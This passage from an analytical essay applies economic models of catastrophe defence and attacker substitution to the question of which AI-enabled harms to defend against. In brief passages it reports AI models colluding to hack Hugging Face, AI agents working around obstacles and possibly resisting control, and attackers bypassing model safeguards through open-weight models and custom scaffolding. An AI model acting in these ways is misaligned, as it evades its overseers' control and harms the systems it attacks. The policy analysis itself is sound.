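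The 40% figure applies only if the other catastrophe is still coming. Without any defence, people at the later date will have a quarter of today's consumption, so protecting them is worth a great deal. Once society has prevented one catastrophe, they will have half of today's, and preventing the other is worth only 33% of what remains, less than the 35% it costs. Society would pay the same 33% if it had only ever faced one catastrophe.

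The price of the first defence doesn't affect whether society should buy the second. Even if someone prevented one of the catastrophes for free, society should still refuse to pay 35% to prevent the other, because total welfare would fall from −3 to −3.08. So the result doesn't come from running out of money, and it is separate from the shortages of staff and time that also limit defence.

### Benefits add, costs multiply

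Martin and Pindyck's full model has no fixed date. Consumption grows steadily, and catastrophes of several types strike at random, each type with a known average frequency. A catastrophe permanently lowers consumption by a random fraction, and the same type can strike again. To compare defences, they convert willingness to pay, *w*, and cost, *τ*, into utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

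B is the benefit and K is the cost. When η is 2, B equals w/(1 − w) and K equals τ/(1 − τ), so for small defences B is close to w and K is close to τ.

The benefits of several defences add up. In this model, expected welfare depends on a single rate, which combines people's impatience with the growth of consumption. Each type of catastrophe lowers that rate by a fixed amount, depending on how often it strikes and how much damage it does. Preventing it restores the same amount whatever else society prevents. (This holds in the full model but only roughly in the two-period example.)

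Costs multiply, because each defence takes its share of what the others have left. Two defences costing 20% each leave 64% of consumption. Society should therefore choose the set of defences with the highest value of

V = (1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / [(1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …]

where doing nothing gives V = 1.

Suppose that society has already decided to prevent catastrophe 1. Preventing catastrophe 2 as well raises V only if

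(1 + B₁ + B₂) / [(1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)] > (1 + B₁) / (1 + K₁)

The factor 1 + K₁ cancels, which leaves 1 + B₁ + B₂ > (1 + B₁)(1 + K₂), or

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

The right-hand side is the hurdle rate, the ratio of benefit to cost that a defence must exceed to be worth adding to those already chosen. It equals 1 plus the sum of the benefits of the defences already chosen, so when there are none it is 1, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

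The hurdle can be very high. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, η is 3 and society would give up 60% of its consumption to prevent one catastrophe, so B₁ is 5.25 and the hurdle is 6.25. A defence against another catastrophe is worth 20% of consumption and costs 10%, but society should turn it down because its ratio of B to K is only 2.39.

Rearranging the condition as B₂/(1 + B₁) > K₂ makes this seem less strange. The left-hand side is the benefit of preventing catastrophe 2 in a world without catastrophe 1. That is the right comparison because a society that has prevented catastrophe 1 lives in such a world.

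Whether society should buy every worthwhile defence depends on how it worked out their worth. If each defence would be worth its cost even if its threat were the only one in the world, society should buy them all, because preventing other threats never lowers a defence's value below that level. If a defence is worth its cost only because other threats remain, society may have to choose, as in the two-period example.

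Risk aversion (η) determines how much those other threats raise the value of a defence. When η is 1, losing 10% of consumption hurts a poor society and a rich one equally, so the other threats have no effect and the ordinary rule works. At very high risk aversion, society should prevent only one catastrophe. Economists usually put η between 2 and 5, where the other threats can have an important effect.

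### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven catastrophes, using rough estimates of how often each strikes, how much consumption it destroys and what it would cost to prevent. For a pandemic, they count deaths as an equivalent loss of consumption. These are the figures for η = 2.

| Catastrophe | Average interval | Average loss | Cost | B | K | B/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
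| Mega-virus | 50 years | 17% | 2% | 0.189 | 0.020 | 9.45 |
| Climate catastrophe | 250 years | 20% | 4% | 0.050 | 0.042 | 1.19 |
| Nuclear terrorism | 25 years | 6% | 3% | 0.095 | 0.031 | 3.06 |
| Bioterrorism | 25 years | 3% | 3% | 0.049 | 0.031 | 1.58 |
| Floods | 6 years | 1% | 2% | 0.065 | 0.020 | 3.25 |
| Storms | 7 years | 1% | 2% | 0.053 | 0.020 | 2.65 |
| Earthquakes | 33 years | 1% | 1% | 0.011 | 0.010 | 1.10 |

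Every ratio is above 1, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend all seven defences. But the best of the 128 possible combinations leaves out the defences against climate catastrophe and earthquakes. The benefits of the other five add up to 0.451, and their costs multiply to 1.128, so V = 1.451/1.128 = 1.286. Buying all seven gives a lower value, V = 1.512/1.187 = 1.274.

With the five defences in place, the hurdle is 1.451, which neither of the omitted defences clears. Bioterrorism has the lowest ratio of the five, at 1.58, but that is above the hurdle of 1.402 set by the other four. The other threats can also determine whether a defence is worth its cost. Preventing a climate catastrophe would cost 4% of consumption, and society would pay 4.8% while the other six threats remain, but only about 3.3% in a world without them.

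On Martin and Pindyck's own figures, though, buying too few defences is a much larger mistake than buying too many, which they warn against. When η is 2, a V of 1.286 is as good as a permanent 28.6% rise in consumption, so the two unnecessary defences among the seven cost society about 1% of its consumption. If society stopped after preventing the mega-virus, it would gain only about 17%.

At η = 4, the best set changes to the mega-virus, the climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism and floods, with a V of about 3.42, compared with 3.23 for all seven. Higher risk aversion gives more weight to rare, severe losses. Willingness to pay to prevent a climate catastrophe rises from 4.8% to 18%, while for bioterrorism, which is more frequent but milder, it rises only from 4.7% to 7.9%. Bioterrorism and storms drop out, although each would still pass the ordinary test.

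Evidence about the threats alone cannot settle which list is right, because the answer also depends on η and the rate at which society discounts the future, which Martin and Pindyck regard as choices for policymakers. Averting the mega-virus is in the best set for every combination of the two values that they plot, but averting all seven threats is best only if both values are low.

Martin and Pindyck's inputs are less reliable than their mathematics. They could use records from 196 countries for floods, storms and earthquakes, but their figures for terrorism are largely subjective, and they assume that preventing bioterrorism costs the same as preventing nuclear terrorism.

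### Counting lost lives

Of the seven rows, bioterrorism is the closest to an AI-enabled harm. Martin and Pindyck assume that an attack would kill few people and do most of its damage through panic and lost trade. That assumption may not hold if AI helped someone release a contagious engineered virus, because the damage could then look more like the mega-virus row.

*Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) later calculated how much difference the deaths make. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which many studies estimate at around seven times a person's lifetime consumption. When η is 2, a death is as bad for society as cutting that person's consumption by seven eighths, and a catastrophe that kills 5% of the population, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza, is as bad as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. When η is 4, the equivalent fall for the same catastrophe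 is 21%.

With these values, society should be willing to give up more than 10% of its consumption to be rid of major pandemics. It would have reason to give up less if economic disasters with other causes were already prevented. The danger of pandemics likewise raises the value of preventing those economic disasters.

Martin and Pindyck also show that society's willingness to pay for two defences together is less than w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the fractions of consumption it would give up for each defence while the other threat remains. This is a tighter limit than their earlier one, w₁ + w₂. If each defence is worth 10% of consumption on its own, both together are worth less than 19%. After giving up 10% for one, society would give up less than 10% of the remainder for the other.

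### Why the worst threat does not always come first

A government cannot always avoid these calculations by dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then moving down the list. Martin and Pindyck give a counterexample, again with η = 2. Preventing a large catastrophe costs a third of consumption, with B = 1 and K = 0.5. Preventing each of two smaller ones costs a fifth, with B = 0.6 and K = 0.25.

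| Catastrophes prevented | V |
|---|---|
| One small | 1.28 |
| Large | 1.33 |
| Large and one small | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Both small | 1.41 |

A government that could buy only one defence should choose the one against the large catastrophe. If it then adds defences one at a time, it will add one of the smaller ones and stop, because adding the last would lower V. This leaves V at 1.39, but the best choice is to buy only the two smaller defences. Together they cost 36% of consumption, only slightly more than the large one, and their combined benefit is 1.2, compared with 1 for the large one.

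Ranking defences by their ratio of benefit to cost can also fail. Suppose one defence has B = 8 and K = 0.4, a ratio of 20, and another has B = 36 and K = 4, a ratio of 9. Buying only the first gives a V of 6.4, buying only the second gives 7.4, and buying both gives 6.4. When there are a few large, indivisible defences, the only safe method is to compare every combination.

Defences against many small threats can also crowd out a defence against a large one. Suppose η is 4 and society faces many small catastrophes. Preventing each one costs 0.5% of consumption and is worth 1%. By Martin and Pindyck's formula, society should then buy a large defence costing 5% only if it is worth at least about 8.7%. This could matter if AI leads to many minor harms, each with its own defence.

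### Partial defence

Most real defences reduce a threat without removing it. Martin and Pindyck's model covers partial defences, because halving the frequency of a catastrophe halves its B. Society would pay more than half as much to halve the frequency as to remove the threat. For the mega-virus at η = 2, for instance, willingness to pay is 15.9% for complete prevention and about 8.6% for halving the frequency.

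Whether society should then ignore a threat completely depends on what the first steps against it cost. In one case Martin and Pindyck consider, each equal cut in a threat's frequency costs the same share of remaining consumption. Society should then deal fully with the threats that clear the hurdle and ignore the rest, normally with at most one threat dealt with only partly. But if the first steps cost almost nothing and the last ones are prohibitively expensive, society should do something about every threat.

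The second case seems closer to many AI-enabled harms. For example, asking for a second proof of identity at login is cheap, while making a network fully secure may be impossible at any price. Deliberately ignoring a threat would be justified only if even measures like the login check failed to clear the hurdle. Martin and Pindyck's result therefore more often supports partial defence against a threat than no defence.

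*Coping with multiple catastrophic threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2016) models a society that can adjust its effort continuously. The likelihood of each catastrophe depends on something that builds up over time, such as pollution, and society decides how much income to spend on limiting it. In the long run, the best policy may be to ignore a threat, reduce it partly or eliminate it.

In one of their examples, a society that faces a single threat spends 40% of its income on it. When a second threat appears with a damage parameter ten times as high, the society spends 50% of its income on eliminating it and cuts spending on the milder threat by only a quarter, to 30% of income. These shares are far too high to be realistic and serve only to illustrate the mechanism.

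Tsur and Zemel also find that a new threat can raise spending on an old one. An additional threat makes catastrophe more likely, so reducing any of the risks becomes more valuable. But society also has to spend more in total, which leaves less to consume and makes further spending more painful. When they add a second threat identical to the first, spending on each rises if the threats are mild enough, because society still has plenty left to consume, but falls if the threats are more damaging. In their model, unlike Martin and Pindyck's, the money already spent on other defences matters.

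*Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats* (2021), a survey of this kind of work, likewise finds that the best response depends strongly on the threat's characteristics. The large numerical models it reviews deal with climate change, so their results don't carry over directly to AI.

### How much this matters for AI-enabled harms

Suppose a defence against some AI-enabled harm costs 0.1% of consumption and is worth 1%. When η is 2, its ratio of B to K is about 10, so it clears the hurdle unless society's other defences have a combined benefit of about 9 or more. The five best defences in the table have a combined benefit of 0.451.

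For identical, independent threats, Martin and Pindyck give a formula for the best number to prevent:

m = 1/log(1 + K) − 1/B

where log is the natural logarithm. It gives about 900 defences of this kind, which together would take 59% of consumption. Even when η is 4, society should buy about 300 of them. No one has proposed that many separate defences against AI-enabled harms, so this result gives no reason to turn down a cheap defence that works well.

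The limit is much lower when the defences are barely worth their cost. In Martin and Pindyck's example, each defence costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%. Society should buy 17 if η is 2, and 6 if η is 4.

The likely cost of AI defence is well below that. If four programmes, against cyberattacks, biological attacks, fraud and unauthorised action by AI systems, each cost 0.5% of consumption, the total would be 2%, about eight times the worldwide estimate for cyber and pandemic defence. If the four are equally valuable and η is 2, society should buy all of them if each is worth more than about 0.508%. The interaction changes the decision only if each programme's value lies between 0.5% and 0.508%, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

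The hurdle depends on benefits rather than costs, so even a society that spends little may face a high hurdle if it removes an enormous threat. Suppose preventing loss of control is worth 60% of consumption and η is 4. The hurdle for every other defence is then 15.6. The defence that costs 0.1% and is worth 1% no longer clears it, because it is worth only about 0.065% once society has prevented loss of control.

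This argument for concentrating on the largest threat depends on how the 1% was calculated. In this example, most of it reflects the possibility that loss of control has already made people poor when the smaller harm strikes. An analyst who left out loss of control would have valued the defence at 0.065% from the start. Martin and Pindyck observe that studies of climate policy usually leave out other catastrophes. If estimates for AI defences are made the same way, society can compare those estimates directly with costs when it expects to deal with the other threats, but they are too low when it expects to leave those threats in place.

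The economic case for choosing among AI-enabled harms is therefore weak as long as effective defences cost a small share of income. But Martin and Pindyck treat consumption as the only scarce resource. A society may be able to afford a defence and still lack the engineers or time to build it.

### Where the model fits badly

Martin and Pindyck assume that catastrophes strike independently and that their average frequency stays constant. AI-enabled harms may come from the same AI systems and become more likely together within a few years. The independence assumption is easier to relax. For example, if one measure prevents two catastrophes, the model can include both benefits and a single cost. The assumption of constant frequency is harder to defend. Martin and Pindyck concede that a climate catastrophe probably becomes more likely over time, and the likelihood of AI-enabled harms could rise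 much faster.

The model also leaves out adversaries. A criminal may switch to whatever society has left undefended, whereas protecting a city against storms doesn't make an earthquake more likely. When criminals can switch, the value of closing one route of attack depends on which others remain open.

If a catastrophe is too likely to destroy almost all consumption, expected welfare becomes infinitely negative and the comparison no longer works. With the figures in the table, this happens once η rises above about 4.3, mainly because of the mega-virus and the climate catastrophe. Human extinction, the worst outcome people fear from loss of control, would be an even more extreme loss.

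Counting deaths separately, using the value of a statistical life, keeps the loss finite, but that value is estimated from people's choices about small risks. Martin and Pindyck caution that people might pay much more to avoid certain death. The method therefore suits a pandemic that kills a few per cent of the population better than a catastrophe that kills everyone.

The result depends on the form the costs take. If defences slowed the growth of consumption, instead of taking a fixed share of it, costs would add up just as benefits do. Society could then judge each defence separately by the ordinary cost-benefit rule. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge this but consider slower growth a much less reasonable way to describe costs. They seem right about vaccines and network security, which someone has to pay for every year. Their view is less clearly right for limits on AI capabilities, where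 the main cost might well be slower growth.

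## What do attackers do when some threats are left undefended?

Threat substitution, in which attackers move from a defended target or method to a less defended one, changes how the value of one defence depends on the others. In Martin and Pindyck's model, each catastrophe that society prevents makes the next defence harder to justify. Suppose instead that an attacker can do damage of 100 by either of two routes and will use whichever is open. If each route costs 15 to close, society can spend 30 to prevent damage of 100. But an analyst who assessed the closures one at a time would reject both, because closing only one route prevents no damage. Separate assessments can therefore lead a society to buy too many defences against natural hazards and too few against human attackers.

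### Dividing a budget that the attacker can see

In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) studies how a government should divide scarce resources among sites when a terrorist group chooses where to strike. In his simplest case, money spent on one site protects no other. He then considers measures such as border defence and intelligence, which protect every site if they work. He also considers threats that come partly from an adversary and partly from nature, such as bioterrorism and new diseases, and the case where the government doesn't know which targets the terrorists prefer.

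A government usually has to commit its money before the attacker chooses a target. *Sequential, Nonzero-Sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) shows that the government should then make the attacker's best remaining option as poor as possible, even if the attacker's gains differ from the government's losses. (Blotto games are models in which opponents divide their forces among several fronts.) If several targets are equally attractive, the attacker chooses the one that hurts the government least, because the government could tip the choice with a tiny shift in spending.

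For example, suppose a large threat could cause a loss of 100, a medium one 60 and a small one 20. Spending one unit of budget on a threat eliminates its loss, and spending part of a unit reduces the loss in proportion. The attacker can see the defences, strikes once and wants to do as much damage as possible. The defender has a budget of 0.8.

The first 0.4 should go to the large threat, which brings its loss down to 60, level with the medium one. From there the defender has to reduce both together, because the attacker will use whichever is worse. If L is the loss that remains on each, the spending on the two threats adds up to

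(1 − L/100) + (1 − L/60) = 0.8

which gives L = 45. The defender spends 0.55 on the large threat, 0.25 on the medium one and nothing on the small one. The attacker can do damage of 45 with either of the first two, and would do only 20 with the third.

The table compares this with other ways to spend the same money. The last column shows the average loss if each threat is equally likely to occur, rather than chosen by an attacker.

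| Spending on large, medium and small threat | Loss if an attacker chooses | Average loss if chance chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.25, 0 | 45 | 36.7 |
| 0.8, 0, 0 | 60 | 33.3 |
| In proportion to the possible loss (0.44, 0.27, 0.09) | 55.6 | 39.3 |
| Equal shares (0.27 each) | 73.3 | 44 |

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found the same contrast in a more general model of this type. A defender facing chance should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect, while one facing an adversary should spread money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of spending in proportion to the risk. In the example, a defender who mistakes an attacker for chance loses 60 instead of 45. The opposite mistake adds only about 3 to the average loss, so a defender who is unsure which it faces has some reason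 to plan for an attacker.

The small threat should get nothing until the budget passes about 1.47. At that point the defender has spent 0.8 on the large threat and 0.67 on the medium one, and each of the three would cause a loss of 20. Before then, money spent on the small threat is wasted, because the attacker can do more damage with one of the other two.

This is a good argument for deliberately neglecting a threat, but only if its full damage is smaller than the damage the other threats could still do after they are defended against. Which threats meet that condition also changes. If AI raised the possible damage of the small threat from 20 to 50, the best split of the 0.8 would become about 0.53, 0.21 and 0.06. And as defences against the larger threats improve, the neglected one eventually becomes the attacker's best option.

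### Equal threats

When threats are equal in size, concentrating the budget on a few works much worse than spreading it evenly. Suppose there are five equally bad threats and a budget of 1. Spending 0.2 on each lets the attacker cause 80% of the possible loss. Spending the whole budget to close one threat lets the attacker cause the full loss by using one of the other four. Even with a budget of 4, closing four threats would not reduce the loss, while an even spread would cut it to 20%.

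Spreading protects less as the threats multiply, since a budget that could fully stop one threat leaves 95% of the loss when split evenly across 20 equal threats. This figure assumes that each defence works in proportion to its funding. If a defence has no effect until it is finished, building a fifth of each of five defences achieves nothing. Often, though, the assumption understates the benefit of spreading, because the cheapest measures do the most. If the first fifth of the money for each defence stopped half of the attacks of that type, an even spread across five threats would leave 50% of the loss.

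*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a harsher contest, in which the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. Even if the defender has an advantage on each front, its payoff falls to zero when there are many fronts, and in equilibrium it sometimes surrenders without any effort. A defender with a 95% chance of holding each front has a 60% chance of holding ten, but only an 8% chance of holding fifty. Effort on one front is wasted unless all the others hold, so the more likely the defender is to lose one front, the less reason it has to defend the rest.

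How discouraging this is for AI-enabled harms depends on whether one success decides everything. A pandemic that killed most people or a permanent loss of control over AI might. But a society that suffers a wave of fraud or a successful ransomware attack can compensate victims, restore systems and continue to benefit from its other defences. For most harms, the example with a maximum loss for each threat is therefore more realistic than Clark and Konrad's all-or-nothing contest.

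### Attackers whose aims are unknown

In the examples so far, the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible. Real attackers may want money or publicity, and the defender may not know which. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) model this case in *Choosing What to Protect*, and Bier (2005) explains the model's policy implications in a report with the same title. The targets can be different places or different ways of attacking one place, so the model also applies to choosing among threats.

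The attacker gains *a* from a successful attack on a target, and the attack succeeds with probability *p*. The attacker knows *a* for each target, sees how well the defender has protected it, and strikes where *a × p* is highest. The defender knows how much it would lose at each target but can only assign probabilities to what *a* is for the attacker. Each extra dollar of protection lowers *p* by less than the one before, and no finite amount brings it to zero.

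Uncertainty about what attackers can or will do gives the defender a reason to spread its budget across threats. In Bier's example, nobody would spend the whole security budget on smallpox, however terrible an attack might be, because the attackers may have no access to the virus or may fear infecting their own communities. It can still be best to leave a target undefended, especially if the budget is small and the targets differ widely in value.

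Securing one target can even increase society's losses if it diverts attackers to a more harmful one. Suppose a hospital network and an online shop would pay an attacker the same ransom, but a successful attack causes society a loss of 100 at the hospital and 40 at the shop. Attacks on the hospital succeed half the time, and defenders can't lower that rate soon. If attacks on the shop succeed 40% of the time, the attacker chooses the hospital, for an expected loss of 50. If the shop relaxes its security until attacks succeed 60% of the time, the attacker switches to the shop and the expected loss falls to 24. Bier concludes that occasional small or moderate attacks could be a sign that a defensive strategy is working.

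The shop's owner would probably disagree, and the same conflict arises in public spending. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a US terrorism grant programme guaranteed every state 0.75% of its funds, and Wyoming got more per person than New York. A second programme began with seven high-risk cities and covered 80 within about a year. Bier argues that such spending takes money from more likely targets and may push attackers towards targets where an attack would do more damage. Officials from small states replied that their citizens had a right to the same protection as everyone else. Their claim is about fairness, so showing that a different allocation would reduce total losses doesn't refute it.

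When owners decide separately, the result can be too much security in total, because each tries to be better protected than its neighbours so that attackers go to them instead. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but that only owners of buildings with more than 100 storeys can afford. If terrorists moved to buildings with 99 storeys, the owners of the tallest buildings would benefit but society hardly would. Something similar may happen if large companies improve their cybersecurity and criminals move on to hospitals and water utilities. Attackers can also switch AI models when one developer adds source-level measures and another doesn't. But computer security also protects others, since a machine that doesn't catch a virus can't pass it on. Owners who ignore that benefit will spend too little.

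Bier's most pessimistic result is that when there are enough similar targets, a single defender does best to protect none of them individually. If one attack would cost $100 million and securing a site costs $2 million, securing more than 50 sites costs more than the attack, and securing only some of them sends the attacker to the rest. A target that stands out as more attractive than the others, such as a capital city's water system among many small ones, may still deserve protection. Otherwise Bier recommends making attacks less worthwhile, for example through better intelligence. She writes that an effective defence requires either changing attackers' incentives or making "hard choices about what not to defend".

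### How often attackers switch

These models assume that attackers notice defences and respond to them. The best-known test of this assumption involves the metal detectors that American airports installed in 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They built a statistical model relating the number of each type of attack to earlier numbers of the other types, then tested for changes after each of six policies began, to check whether a policy against one method had affected the others.

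After airports installed metal detectors, skyjackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. Better security at American embassies had a similar effect. In *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (2001), Enders and Sandler note that attacks on embassies, which usually injured nobody, became less common, while assassinations of embassy staff outside the secure grounds became more common. The added security reduced attacks on the embassies but may have made the overall outcome worse. Enders and Sandler recommend making every method of attack harder at once, for example by cutting off terrorists' resources.

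CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime prevention measures, summarizes a review of five studies of airport security. On average, stricter security led to about 6.3 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other types. The combined effect was not statistically significant. This is consistent with complete substitution but doesn't prove it, because the studies may have been unable to detect a moderate change in the total. Four of the five used data from the same two decades, so they are not really independent tests. A count of attacks also doesn't show whether the new attacks were as harmful as the hijackings they replaced.

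Later work found a more mixed pattern. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) used a different database and looked only at terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced. It compared trends in the groups' methods, targets and weapons before and after. Some attacks moved elsewhere, but there was also a diffusion of benefits, a fall in crime in places or forms that a measure wasn't aimed at.

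Criminologists have studied the same question for ordinary crime and call the switch "displacement". The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing tabulates a 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting, which included more than 570 checks for displacement or diffusion.

| What could shift | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
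| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactic | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Criminologists often cite the bottom row as evidence that crime doesn't simply move. Guerette and Bowers also concluded that when displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the original reduction in crime. Similarly, Braga, Papachristos and Hureau (2012) reviewed 19 studies in *Hot spots policing effects on crime* and found that concentrating police on a few high-crime places prevents crime there and in the surrounding areas.

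The overall balance depends heavily on the figures for place, however, and a society that chooses among threats needs to know whether attackers change their offence, target or tactic. Across those three rows combined, evaluators saw displacement in 27% of checks and diffusion in only 17%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence consistent with displacement. The percentages are only a rough guide because they show how often evaluators saw displacement, not how much crime moved. An evaluation that looked in the wrong place would also have missed it.

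The evidence suggests that some attackers switch when a defence blocks them, so the defence usually prevents less harm than the blocked attacks would have caused. But attackers don't usually all switch, and a society that closes one of five routes will probably gain something. Online attackers may switch more readily than burglars, because they can reach distant targets without travelling and can try many with little effort. Nobody in this literature has measured how readily attackers who use AI switch.

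### Which AI-enabled harms have an adversary who chooses

Cyberattacks and fraud fit the models best. Criminals look for victims who will pay and are easy to reach, and states look for a way into a particular network. If banks make one type of scam harder, the people behind it still want money and have most of the skills for another. Similarly, an organised manipulation campaign that one platform blocks can move to another.

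Biological attacks also involve a choice, but fewer people are able to make it. A group that wants mass casualties might switch from one pathogen to another that existing vaccines don't cover. It is less likely to replace a failed biological plan with bank fraud, which serves a different purpose. Disease also resembles Powell's case of a threat with both strategic and natural causes. Monitoring for it may push a terrorist towards another weapon, but it still helps against natural outbreaks, so substitution can't cancel its whole benefit.

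Unauthorised action by AI systems is harder to classify. An agent that deletes a database by mistake isn't searching for a weak point, and preventing that mistake doesn't make another more likely. An agent that pursues a goal and works around obstacles is much more like an attacker. The OpenAI models that colluded to hack Hugging Face had to find a way in, just as human intruders would. Monitoring only one of the routes open to such a system could lead it to use another. Clark and Konrad's model may fit well in the extreme case of a highly capable AI that resists control.

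Most of the slow harms involve no attacker choosing which weakness to exploit. Institutions that gradually hand decisions to AI, for example, are not trying to get past anyone's defences. But people who want to concentrate power in their own hands may try to, and they can turn to whichever institution has the weakest safeguards.

Substitution is therefore likely to be strong within a domain and weak between domains. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* quotes Enders as saying that terrorists facing higher costs will switch to "other similar types of attacks". A government that secures power stations but not water systems should expect attackers to switch to water systems. If it spends more on cybersecurity and less on biological defence, it has less reason to fear that hackers will become bioterrorists, although a hostile state with both capabilities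 could switch. Across domains, the main question is still how much damage each defence prevents for its cost.

### Deterrence

An attacker can also decide not to attack. Bier represents this choice with an opportunity cost, which includes the resources an attack uses, the risk of retaliation and whatever else the attacker could do instead. If no target offers more than this cost, the attacker does not attack.

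Suppose the attacker in the example with losses of 100, 60 and 20 attacks only if it can cause a loss of more than 50. With a budget of about 0.67, the defender can bring both larger threats down to 50, so the attacker does not attack and the loss is zero. If the threshold drops to 30, the defender needs a budget of 1.2 to deter the attack. A defender with a budget of 0.8 would therefore prevent the attack at a threshold of 50 but lose 45 at a threshold of 30.

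Bier finds that a higher opportunity cost for the attacker can raise or lower the best level of defence. If the cost is low, raising it makes defence more valuable because deterrence becomes achievable. If it is already high, attacks are so unlikely that further defence is seldom useful, which is why countries spend little on protection against their allies.

AI probably lowers the opportunity cost of many attacks, because the computing is cheap. Deterrence then depends mostly on the chance of punishment, which may be small for a criminal in a country that won't prosecute.

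### Secrecy

In Bier's model, a defender who has allocated defences well does better to announce them than to keep them secret, even though this shows attackers where the weak points are. An attacker who can see that the most valuable targets are well protected may choose a less damaging one or give up, but may strike a valuable target if the defences are secret.

The argument for secrecy is stronger when a defence can't be divided. An air marshal is either on a flight or not, and if there are too few marshals for every flight, attackers shouldn't know which flights have one. Suppose the defender can close only one of the five equal threats. If the attacker knows which one, the attacker succeeds every time. If the defender picks one at random and keeps the choice secret, the attacker has to guess and is stopped a fifth of the time, so the average loss is 80%, the same as for an even spread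 of partial defences.

Bier gives other exceptions. Decoy computers work only if intruders mistake them for valuable ones, and some hackers prefer well-defended systems for the challenge. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) describes a dilemma in which visible extra spending on a vulnerable site reduces the damage there but may reveal to the attacker that the site is vulnerable.

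A government cannot rely on secrecy to hide which threats it leaves undefended, because budgets are usually public and attackers can test many defences themselves. Even the small group that knew about the PHP flaws could not keep them secret until the patch was ready.

### What attackers are able to do

Attackers can switch only to methods they can carry out. In the example of five equal threats, suppose some attackers know only one method, say phishing, and the rest can use any of the five. Spending the whole budget of 1 on phishing defenses stops all the phishing specialists but none of the others. Spreading it evenly reduces the damage from every attacker by 20%. So concentrating on phishing is better if the specialists would cause more than a fifth of the damage.

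This may explain some of the limited displacement in ordinary crime, and it supports concentrating defenses on the familiar routes by which most cyber incidents begin. But the advantage could shrink as AI improves, because a model that helps a phisher write malware lets a specialist switch to another kind of attack. In biology, a lack of practical skill will probably limit switching for longer, since novices with AI still struggled in the laboratory in 2025.

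AI may also free attackers from having to choose among targets. In most of these models the attacker strikes only once, but AI agents can help one group attack many organisations within days, as in the China-linked campaign that CrowdStrike described. If the attacker in the worked example can carry out all three attacks, a budget of 0.8 is best spent entirely on the large threat. The total loss is then 100, compared with 110 for the split that was best against a single strike. Defending one target no longer diverts the attack to another, so each defence is worth the damage it prevents at its own target.

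## Which defences work against several threats at once?

A shared defence lowers the damage from several threats. If an attacker switches methods, a shared defence may still work, while a defence against only the first method no longer helps. Shared defences could also let society protect against more threats with limited money and engineers. If they worked well enough against enough threats, society would not have to choose which threats to defend against.

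### When a shared defence is the better buy

Suppose a society can spend a fixed sum either on one shared defence or on several separate ones. The shared defence removes a fraction *s* of the damage from every threat. Each separate defence removes a fraction *d*, but only from its own threat, and the money may not stretch to all of them. If the threats it does cover account for a share *c* of all expected damage, the shared defence is better when

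s > d × c

Take ten threats and separate defences that each stop 80% of the damage from one threat.

| Situation | The shared defence is better if it stops more than |
|---|---|
| Ten equal threats, money for three separate defences | 24% of each threat |
| Money for three, but those three threats cause 70% of the damage | 56% |
| Money for all ten | 80% |
| Ten equal threats, money for three, and an attacker who strikes once and can use any of the ten | 0% |

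In the last row, the attacker uses one of the seven undefended threats, so any shared defence that works at all is better. In the second row, most of the damage comes from a few threats, so the shared defence has to be quite strong to do as well.

A society can also buy both a shared defence and one aimed at a single threat, though each then adds less than it would alone. If the shared defence has already prevented 30% of the damage from a threat, a defence that stops 80% of the remaining damage prevents 56% of the original damage instead of 80%.

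The test's main weakness is that nobody has measured *s* for most real defences. It is also zero for many combinations, since clean air, for example, does not protect against ransomware. In practice, "every threat" has to mean every threat of a particular kind, and some kinds are much broader than others.

### Safeguards on the models themselves

Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, release them in stages, screen what users ask and what the model answers, and require customers to prove who they are before getting help with hacking or virology. These measures cover cyberattacks, biological attacks and fraud because the same model could help with all three.

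Safeguards on a restricted model only stop attackers who have no good substitute for it. If those attackers would cause 60% of the damage and the safeguards stop 90% of their attempts, the safeguards prevent 54% of the damage. If open-weight models improve until only 10% of the damage depends on restricted models, the same safeguards prevent 9%.

In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe several ways this share can shrink. Developers usually test a model before release and choose safeguards to match what it can do, but users can then get better results from it by giving it more computing time for each answer. One such technique let a model with only 4 billion parameters perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models are now old, but the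 method doesn't depend on them.

Users can also build better software around a model. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software flaw. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers can't test everything that outsiders will build, and once people know how to build such a system, that knowledge spreads freely. Governments may gain a further advantage by combining a model with classified data or specialised equipment. Goemans and colleagues still expect safeguards on models to matter, but they also want rules for the companies, agents and cloud services involved, with societal resilience as a complement.

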